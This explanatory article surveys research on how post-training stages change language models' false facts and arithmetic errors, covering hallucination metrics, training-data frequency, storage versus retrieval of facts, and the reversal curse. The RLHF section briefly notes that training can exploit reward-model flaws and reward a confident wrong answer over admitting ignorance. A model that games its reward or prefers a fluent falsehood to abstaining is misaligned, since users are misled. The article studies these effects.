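# How alignment tuning affects factual recall and arithmetic errors in language models

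## The two kinds of error and the stages of training

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers further train the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to answer a question instead of just continuing it. This further training, called alignment tuning or post-training, affects two of the most obvious kinds of mistake these models make, false facts and arithmetic errors.

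One kind of error is a false fact. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a clear factual falsehood, in which a user asks who wrote the novel *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold* and the model answers Ian Fleming instead of John le Carré. The other kind is a wrong sum. In an invented example, the model adds 4,738 and 2,964 and gets 7,602 instead of 7,702, which leaves out the 1 carried into the hundreds column.

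The same process produces both errors. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. No step checks the output against a library catalogue or the rules of addition. Fleming is a likely continuation because he is a famous British spy novelist, and 7,602 is likely because it has the right length and three of its four digits are correct.

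Without search, a model can name a novel's author only if that fact appeared in its training text or it makes a lucky guess, because the title doesn't determine the author. But a sum can be calculated from the numbers being added, so a model that has learned a procedure for adding can give the right total for two numbers that never appeared together in training.

### From text to a base model

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. A model's parameters are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from a particular input, so they change with every prompt. Whatever a model retains about le Carré must therefore be stored in its parameters, while its activations contain the intermediate results for the current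 question.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model learns from a vast body of text to assign a high probability to each next token. The penalty for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The penalty is calculated the same way whether the text is true or false.

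*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, with versions of 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on another 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents in a shorter stage. Even that much text could not include every sum of two eight-digit numbers, because there are 8.1 quadrillion possible pairs.

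The result is a base model, which is poor at conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, gives the example of a base model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. In another of its examples, Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B continues a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It correctly names George W. Bush but follows this with text about governors, gambling law and calendar trivia that a user wouldn't want.

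### The tuning stages

Alignment tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model learns to imitate the desired answer to each prompt token by token, with the same loss function as in pretraining. A chat template adds special tokens to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. SFT gives no credit for a different answer that is also correct, and it doesn't teach a model to say "I don't know" unless some of the example answers do so.

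In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model, to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. The language model answers a set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving far from the starting model limits how much the training can exploit flaws in the reward model. The reward is thus an estimate of what a rater would prefer, and a rater who has never heard of the novel may well prefer a fluent "Ian Fleming" to an admission of ignorance.

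Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs but needs no reward model. It minimises, over all pairs,

−log σ( β × [ log(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)) ] )

where p is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability the starting model gave it, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that the developers choose. Only the gap between the two answers counts. The chosen answer may even become less likely, provided the rejected one falls further.

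The word "preference" can also mislead, because often no person has expressed one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 of the pairs for Olmo 3, in which the answer from a model with 32 billion parameters was always chosen over the answer from one with 0.6 billion.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. The model makes several attempts at each prompt, such as a mathematics problem with a known result, and the attempts that pass earn a reward. This is the only training stage that rewards correctness itself. It suits arithmetic better than facts about obscure novels only because checkable mathematics problems are easy to find. Under a plain pass-or-fail reward, "I don't know" earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer.

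The amount of data used in these stages has grown, and its split between them has changed. Lambert reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for RLHF. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and about 10,000 prompts for RLVR. In the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, the last stage alone used about 105,000 prompts, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

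The order of the training stages also varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares several open models, including Apertus 1.5 and a version of Olmo 3. Apertus 1.5 went through SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO, while the Olmo 3 version went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Some developers in 2026 train a set of specialist models and then distil them into one. "Tuned" can therefore refer to quite different kinds of training, and a finding about one recipe may not hold for another.

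### Right, wrong and abstained

The percentage of questions a model answers correctly does not show how often it gave a wrong answer and how often it declined to answer. Scoring with three grades separates the two. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with one indisputable answer each, and graded every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A false answer counts as incorrect even if the model hedges. For example, a response is incorrect if it names the right footballer but adds that another player may also have scored, even if the model says it is not totally sure. A 2024 study in *Nature*, discussed in a later section, also uses three grades.

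The three counts give two measures. Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. The hallucination rate is wrong / (wrong + abstained), which is how often the model gave a false answer instead of abstaining when it did not answer correctly.

Suppose two models each face the same 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
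| Model A | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40% | 20 / 60 = 33% |
| Model B | 50 | 45 | 5 | 50% | 45 / 50 = 90% |

A ranking by accuracy would put Model B first. But B answers 35 more questions than Model A, and gets only 10 more right and 25 more wrong. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, A scores higher when each wrong answer loses more than 0.4 points.

Real models differ in the same way. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 specialist questions to 36 models, with an instruction to answer only when confident. In November 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 shared the top accuracy, 39%, with a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus was right on 36%, and its overall score implies that it was wrong on only about 31%. (Their formula also counts partially correct answers in the denominator, which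 lowers the rate a little.)

The hallucination rate can also mislead. A model that never abstains scores 100% even if it makes only one mistake in a thousand questions, so the rate describes what a model does when it lacks the answer and should not be reported alone. Definitions also vary. *KGHaluBench* (2026) excludes abstentions and divides false answers by attempted ones. Under that definition, model A would still score 33%, by coincidence, but model B would drop from 90% to 47%.

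### Frequency, type and detectability

Tuning might change how often a model errs, what kind of errors it makes, or how easy its errors are to spot. Evidence about one of these does not settle the others.

Frequency is how often the model makes errors, as measured by accuracy and the hallucination rate. Type is what the wrong output looks like. "Ian Fleming" is a real author from the right genre, so it is a different kind of error from a made-up name. Similarly, a lost carry differs from a misread problem, even if each produces one wrong sum. Detectability is whether a user or a monitoring program can identify errors without knowing the right answers, using either the model's confidence or its activations. Calibration is how well the model's confidence matches its correctness.

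Tuning could make a model wrong less often but more confident when it is wrong. Suppose it cuts a model's wrong answers from 30 in a hundred to 20, but the base model gave its 30 a low probability and the tuned model gives its 20 a high one. A filter that discards low-confidence answers would catch most of the base model's wrong answers but none of the tuned model's, so more false statements would reach the user after tuning.

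### Why base and tuned models are hard to compare

The obvious experiment is to give a base model and its tuned version the same questions and count the errors, but the prompt format can make the comparison unfair. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of a small Qwen model produced gibberish when prompted in chat format because it could not parse the template's markers. Plain text puts the tuned model at a disadvantage instead. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) first gave both kinds of model the same prompt, then retested 21 tuned models in their own templates because the shared prompt could have been unfair to them. Giving each model its native format avoids both problems but changes the prompt along with the model. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) has the cleaner design because it runs both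 base and tuned models with and without the template.

The prompt format can greatly affect how often a tuned model is confidently wrong. Huang and colleagues asked models 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 95%. The base version of LLaMA-3-8B produced 18, while the tuned version produced 637 with its chat template and 108 without it. The researchers conclude that changed parameters explain most of the increase, but for this model most of it disappears when the template is removed. Even the comparison without the template is inexact, because the base model's prompt included an instruction and two solved examples and the tuned model's did not. The paper also contradicts itself on accuracy. In one table, tuning lowers Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52.3% to 41.6%, but in a breakdown by benchmark, accuracy rises on both benchmarks.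 The paper is therefore poor evidence of how often tuned models err, though it may still be useful evidence about their confidence.

Researchers usually put a few solved examples before the question, a method called few-shot prompting, so that a base model can continue the pattern. Without them, some base models cannot take the test. *Do Large Language Models Know About Facts?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports 36.9% accuracy for the base model OPT-6.7B with examples and no score without them. The model's overall score of 18.8% is about what results from counting the missing scores as zeros, so it reflects trouble with the format at least as much as a lack of factual knowledge.

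Evaluations often give tuned models no examples in the prompt, because people usually use them without any. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) tested local knowledge in 31 languages, giving base models five examples and chat models none. Answers had to match a reference word for word. Qwen2.5 72B scored 19.7% as a base model and 2.5% after tuning. Chat models often strayed from the required format, even though the researchers cleaned up the outputs before scoring. The scores alone cannot show how much of the drop is due to lost recall.

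In mathematics, too, whether the base or tuned model does better can depend on the set-up. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. On the school word problems in GSM8K, the base version of Llama3-70B led its tuned version by about 4 points when given eight examples and by about 33 points when given none. On a harder set, the base version of Qwen3-14B led by 10.8 points under one grading program and by 0.8 under another that was better at recognising equivalent formulas. The base and tuned models also generated their 20 attempts by different methods, so even a stable gap would not isolate the effect of tuning.

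Grading factual answers raises similar problems. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revision of SimpleQA, lists recurring cases in which automatic graders disagreed over whether an approximate number is correct or whether a response attempts an answer. The second kind of disagreement moves responses between "wrong" and "abstained", which changes the hallucination rate without changing accuracy.

Finally, a base model may already have been trained on the kind of data used in tuning. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and worked reasoning into the later part of Olmo 3's base training to prepare the model for tuning. A comparison that starts from that base model misses whatever those examples had already changed. The Olmo team publishes its training data and the checkpoints after each stage, so researchers can at least look for the change stage by stage. For most commercial models, they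 have only the final version.

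## Why facts that are rare in the training data are answered wrongly

Open training data lets researchers count the documents that mention a fact and compare the count with how often a model gets the fact right. Since 2022, several groups have found that accuracy rises with the count. A model may get a rare fact wrong because the training text does not contain it, because it appears too rarely for the model to store it, or because the model stores it in a form that a question does not retrieve.

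### Document counts and page views

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used a program to find named people, places and things in 2.1 terabytes of training text. For each quiz question, they counted the documents that contain both its subject and its answer. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, these would be documents that mention both Dante and Florence, even if they don't say he was born there. When the researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful.

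BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, correctly answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had around 10 relevant documents in its training data, and over 55% of those that had around 10,000. People who had the source text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that the model did worse on those questions for some reason other than their difficulty.

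The researchers also tested whether relevant documents in the training data cause a model to answer accurately. They trained one 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web corpus and another on the same corpus without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may account for some of the drop.

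In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page as a proxy for how often it appears in training data, partly because OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text. Their test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions made from a database of facts, covering 16 relations such as a person's occupation or a film's director. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. On those 4,000, an open model with 20 billion parameters scored 16% and one with 6 billion scored 15%.

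Some of those correct answers were probably guesses. A model can often infer a person's nationality from their name, or guess "red" when asked for a colour. Accuracy on questions about countries was high and hardly depended on popularity, while accuracy on questions about directors rose steadily with popularity.

The two groups disagreed about whether larger models would help. Mallen and colleagues found that size mostly improved recall of popular facts. Kandpal and colleagues found steady gains on rare facts too, but so slow that BLOOM would need more than a quintillion parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That forecast extrapolates from one family of 2022 models and is weak evidence about models trained differently. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes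 hallucinations* (2026), and it answered 71% of the questions correctly. SimpleQA includes obscure questions, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president, but does not sort them by number of relevant documents.

### Newer measurements on open models

The link between frequency and accuracy also appears in newer models with open training data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.74 between how often a subject and its answer appear together and the accuracy of OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the makers of Olmo 3. In one exception, the model named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although star and constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. Some star names hint at the constellation, as Alpha Centauri does, so the model may again be guessing.

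*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) measured recall in 12 languages at ten checkpoints during a model's training. By about 30,000 training steps, the model was more likely to recall facts that appeared more often in the training data, and this link then grew stronger. In many languages, the model also got a substantial number of rare facts right, mainly because it had learned them in another language. Counting how often a fact appears in one language can therefore underestimate the model's exposure to it.

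Accuracy also depends on which name the question uses. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about the same facts under different names. Pythia-12B, an open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. For the ten models with open training data, including four sizes of OLMo 2, accuracy rose with the frequency of both the person or thing and the particular name used. The correlation between accuracy and the frequency of the person or thing was weak, between 0.06 and 0.15, when the frequency of the name was held constant. These figures leave out the rarest cases because the researchers had to drop every name that their program did not find in the text.

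### From classification errors to false statements

Models make more errors on rare facts, but counting those errors does not show whether a better model could avoid them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a base model cannot avoid some of them, even if its training text contains no falsehoods. Their proof compares generating valid text with recognising it.

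The plausible texts on a subject can be divided into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. In the recognition task, half the examples are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. Any base model can serve as the classifier by labeling a text valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and an error otherwise.

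If the classifier accepts an error as valid, the model generates that error with probability above 1/|E|. The recognition task presents the same error with probability 1/(2|E|). Accepted errors therefore make up at least twice as large a share of the model's output as they do of the recognition task's examples.

If the classifier rejects a valid text, the model gave that text a low probability. If the model is calibrated, low-probability texts make up about the same share of its output as of the training distribution, where they are all valid. Valid texts can account for very little of that share in the model's output, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

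Adding the two cases gives

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V| / |E| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that does. This is a weaker condition than full calibration, because it concerns only one threshold. Pretraining should keep δ small. If the two shares differed, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a constant and rescaling would reduce the loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum.

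For example, suppose a model has learned nothing about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, so δ is zero and the classifier rejects them all. This is incorrect only for the true date, but that date makes up half of the recognition task, so the misclassification rate is one half. The error rate must then be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual chance of naming a wrong date is 364/365, also 99.7%.

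### The bound for arbitrary facts

Most models have learned some birthdays and not others. To cover this case, Kalai and colleagues define arbitrary facts, for which each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. Knowing one person's birthday then gives no help with another's. A singleton is a question that the training data answers exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

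error rate ≥ sr − 2 / min|E꜀| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where min|E꜀| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, 364 for birthdays. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already published an earlier version that did not allow for questions or for answers of "I don't know".

The singleton rate enters the proof through a statistical estimate that Alan Turing devised. The share of items that appear only once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new, because a sample with many singletons has probably missed many other items. The rest of the proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that training cannot depend on an answer that the training data does not contain. The missing answers can therefore be treated as if they were picked at random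 after training. On those questions the classifier does no better than chance, so its misclassification rate is one half, which the bound doubles to one. The error rate is then at least the chance that a question is new, minus the small terms.

Suppose a training corpus has 100 million statements of birthdays. Of these, 80 million concern 5 million people who appear repeatedly, and 20 million concern people who appear once. The singleton rate is 20 million divided by 100 million, or 20%. The theorem uses this rate, not the share of people who appear once, which is 80%. The second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the third subtracts 1.5, so a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. With the same proportions but only a million statements, the third term is almost 12 points and the bound falls below 8%. With 10,000 statements, the bound is negative and gives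 no information.

Kalai and colleagues describe such a case as errors on at least 20% of birthday facts. This rate assumes that questions come up in the same proportions as in the training text, so famous people count for more. The unavoidable errors concern people whose birthdays the text never gives, not those who appear once. The paper also proves that a calibrated algorithm can keep its error rate to at most about 20.1% in the example above by memorising every birthday in the corpus, including the singletons, and guessing only the missing ones. The theorem therefore explains why a base model invents absent facts, but not why BLOOM failed on facts that appeared in ten documents.

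### Which models and facts the bound covers

The bound depends on calibration, and a model can avoid it by abstaining. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and neither does one that looks up a fixed list of answers and otherwise abstains. Both are badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, so δ is large and the bound gives no information. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Adding "I don't know" to the pretraining text isn't enough, because a calibrated model abstains only as often as the phrase appears in that text. Tuning could in principle teach a model to abstain more, but the same researchers argue that common grading methods reward guessing, as discussed in a later section.

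Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by training very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. It did not reach 100% because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose.

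They then fine-tuned language models on invented biographies and deliberately worsened the models' calibration by repeating some examples. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40% in T5-Small, with little effect on accuracy. In two versions of GPT-2, repetition at the end increased false statements, while repetition at the start reduced them by 8 to 10%. Miscalibration can therefore reduce errors, as the theorem allows, but not reliably. The models were also small and dated from 2019 and 2020, and the experiment used fine-tuning instead of pretraining.

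The other main assumption is that the facts follow no pattern. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year *The Shining* came out, which no rule determines. Sums follow a rule, so the singleton rate doesn't predict arithmetic errors. Many facts are partly predictable, such as a person's nationality when their name suggests it, and a model can do better than the bound on these.

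Models can also get facts wrong when the singleton rate is low. Publications tend to appear many times in training text, in reference lists and on authors' websites, yet models are notorious for inventing references. By contrast, models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, which also appear often. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. Their general inequality covers such failures, since a poor model also classifies badly, but it does not predict which facts a model will store badly.

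### Facts learned in a single wording

A model may memorise a fact perfectly and still be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this using invented people, so that they could control everything the model read. They wrote a six-sentence biography for each of 100,000 people, giving a date of birth, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained a small model from scratch on these texts alone, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people. They then tested it on the same questions about the other half, whose biographies it had read during training without seeing any questions about them.

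| Biographies in pretraining | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One text per person, fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings per person, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences shuffled five times | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

The model in the first row was trained on each biography 540 times and could reproduce the texts almost perfectly. Neither more repetition nor a model more than five times as large helped. Most of the first model's few correct answers were dates of birth, which always came straight after the name in the biographies.

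To find where the model stored each fact, Allen-Zhu and Li used a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. When the model had trained on one text per person, the probe's accuracy in identifying the employer was only 2% before the word preceding the employer's name, and almost 100% at that word. The model had linked the employer to the whole preceding passage, including the date of birth and university, instead of to the person. A question that gives only the name doesn't include that passage. When the model had trained on varied and shuffled texts, the probe could read all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the name had appeared.

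Document counts may also predict accuracy because a fact that appears in 10,000 documents has usually been worded in more ways than a date that appears in a single obituary. Kandpal and colleagues could not separate the effect of the number of mentions from that of their variety, but in the biography experiment, variety was what improved accuracy.

Real training conditions are less harsh than those in the first row of the table. When some people had varied biographies, the model also answered more questions correctly about people who had only one. Mixing the questions into pretraining, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, raised accuracy with single biographies to 86.6%, although four-fifths of the entries in that mixture were questions and answers. The Olmo 3 recipe does something similar on a smaller scale by including instruction data late in base training. Poor access to stored facts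 is still a serious problem, because large models encode most rare facts, as the next section shows.

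## Facts that are stored but not retrieved

In Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiment, a small model stored facts that it could not retrieve when asked. Other researchers have looked for such facts in models trained on ordinary text by intervening in the network while it recalls a fact or by asking about the same fact in several ways.

### The steps of recall

Current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own representation, a list of activations. Attention adds information from earlier tokens to this representation, and a small network called an MLP then transforms each token's representation separately. The model predicts the next token from the last token's representation in the top layer. To continue "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", it must therefore move information about the Space Needle to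 the word "downtown".

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find which activations carry this information. They first run the model normally and save its activations. They then run it again with random noise added to the tokens of "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely. In a third run they keep the noise but restore the saved activations at one token and one layer. The effect of those activations is

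P(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

In GPT-2 XL, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 statements. Restoring the original hidden state at the last token of the name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring only the MLP's contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only attention's recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about a subject and add them to its representation once the model has processed the whole name.

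Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced the information from there to the answer in the same model and in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. In their example, the model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". MLPs in the early and middle layers first add many related attributes to the representation of the subject's last token. For "Iron Man", the words closest to this representation included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs cut the share of related words among the closest words by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

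The relation, "is owned by", then passes to the last token of the prompt. In the upper layers, attention at that token extracts the requested attribute from the subject's representation. Geva and colleagues established this order by blocking attention from the last token to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45%, and the effect was largest in earlier layers. Before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words that matched the subject's representation, so attention selected one attribute from many.

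Geva and colleagues analysed only facts that the models recalled correctly, so their account does not show which step goes wrong when a model fails to produce a fact it has stored.

### What causal tracing can locate

To test their idea about storage, Meng and colleagues changed the parameters of a single middle-layer MLP so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. Such edits usually worked, even on paraphrased prompts. This seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the model stores facts.

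If causal tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit should work best at the layer it identifies. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. At the layer normally edited, the tracing effect and edit success had a correlation of −0.13, and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the edited layers, yet the edits still changed the model's answer.

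A successful edit therefore does not prove that the model stored the original fact in the edited parameters, since the edit may override a fact stored elsewhere. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) also reports that many individual facts do not show the average pattern Meng and colleagues found, and that edits carry over poorly to synonyms and reversed statements. Causal tracing shows which activations can restore an answer, but this is weaker evidence about which parameters hold the fact. The dispute casts less doubt on the order of the recall steps, because Geva and colleagues established it by a different method. The section on internal activations discusses whether tuning moves stored facts.

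### Encoded facts and known facts

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) defined storage by what a model can do, which let them test commercial models whose parameters are secret. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, asks ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again.

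Two of the ten questions test encoding. In one, the model has to continue the opening of the Wikipedia article, which is cut off just before Paterson's name. In the other, the passage ends with a question about the bassist. Four questions without the passage test knowledge. Two are direct questions, which ask for the bassist in different wordings, and two are reverse questions, which give Paterson's name and ask for the band. The last four repeat these as multiple-choice questions.

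Each model answered every question eight times and passed it if more than half of the gradable answers were correct. A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tests, and knows the fact if it passes all four knowledge questions. Calderon and colleagues tested knowledge with and without thinking (text a model writes before its final answer), but always tested encoding without it.

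This gives five profiles, shown here as percentages of all facts for six of the 13 models. Gemma is Google's family of open models.

| Model | Encoding failure (neither encoded nor known) | Recall failure (encoded, not known) | Direct recall (encoded, known without thinking) | Recall with thinking (encoded, known only with thinking) | Inference without encoding (known only with thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
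| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, however, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts, respectively, despite having encoded them. (The paper's introduction gives 25 to 33%.) In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall without it, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

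Calderon and colleagues' figures for the Gemma 3 family show that larger models directly recalled a larger share of the facts they encoded. The share was 6% for the 1-billion-parameter version and 24%, 37% and 47% for the versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion. They nevertheless conclude that a larger model stores more facts but does not necessarily recall them better. Recall failures are more common in the larger versions because those versions encode many more facts.

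### How large the gap is

The size of the gap depends partly on the definitions. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but counts as knowing it only if it answers all four knowledge questions correctly. Both encoding tests ask for the bassist, as do the two direct knowledge questions, while the other two ask for the band. GPT-5 answered all four questions correctly for 65% of the facts it encoded and the two direct ones for 83%, so counting only the direct questions lowers the share of encoded facts it could not recall from 35% to 17%.

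The passage in the encoding tests, typically about 100 words long, may also help a model guess. The researchers tried to exclude guessable answers, and Gemma 3 1B passed the tests for only 14% of the facts when given the same passages, so a weak model can seldom guess the answer from the context, but a stronger model is better at guessing. Testing models on passages about events after their training data ends would show how much of the 95 to 98% is guesswork.

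Wikipedia is also a favourable source because developers are likely to include it in pretraining, and even its least-read articles cover subjects that someone thought worth an entry. A model may well not have stored a fact that appears once in a local newspaper, so the high encoding rates may not hold for such facts.

All 13 models had already been tuned, which is the study's main limitation for judging the effects of tuning. Without base models for comparison, the study cannot show whether tuning widened or narrowed the recall gap.

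### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of about 21 points. Thinking narrowed the gap to 12.5 points.

Kandpal and colleagues could not tell from document counts whether a model had failed to store a rare fact or failed to retrieve it. On WikiProfile, the recall gap was substantially larger than the encoding gap in ten of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which often had not encoded the rare facts. A larger share of the errors in older and smaller models may therefore come from facts they never stored.

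Changing the wording of a question made no significant difference in any of 104 tests. However, Nishida and colleagues found an effect when they used a different name for the same person, such as Jack Back for David Guetta. Recall may depend more on which name the prompt contains than on the words around it, which would fit a mechanism that starts by enriching the subject's name.

### The reversal curse

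Reverse questions are harder than direct ones for most models. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, studied an extreme form of this by fine-tuning GPT-3 on invented facts. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that all kept the name and description in the same order. Some facts put the description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne", and others put the name first. Given a description and asked for the name, the largest model was right 96.7% of the time for description-first facts and 0% of the time for name-first facts. For the name-first facts, the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

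The model could draw the reverse conclusion when the statement was in the prompt, so the failure likely comes from how it learns rather than from a lack of logic. Training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A, but does not directly make A more probable after B. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversed task on which Llama scored 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) reduced the problem in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* by also training on text in reverse order, with names left intact.

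Real facts show a milder asymmetry. When asked about 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 named a parent 79% of the time, but given those parents, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Llama-1 base models showed the same asymmetry, so tuning cannot be its only cause. The gap was even smaller on WikiProfile, perhaps because other training documents give many of these facts in the opposite order. GPT-5 directly recalled 83% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse.

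The disadvantage for reverse questions disappeared in multiple choice. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to retrieve it in one.

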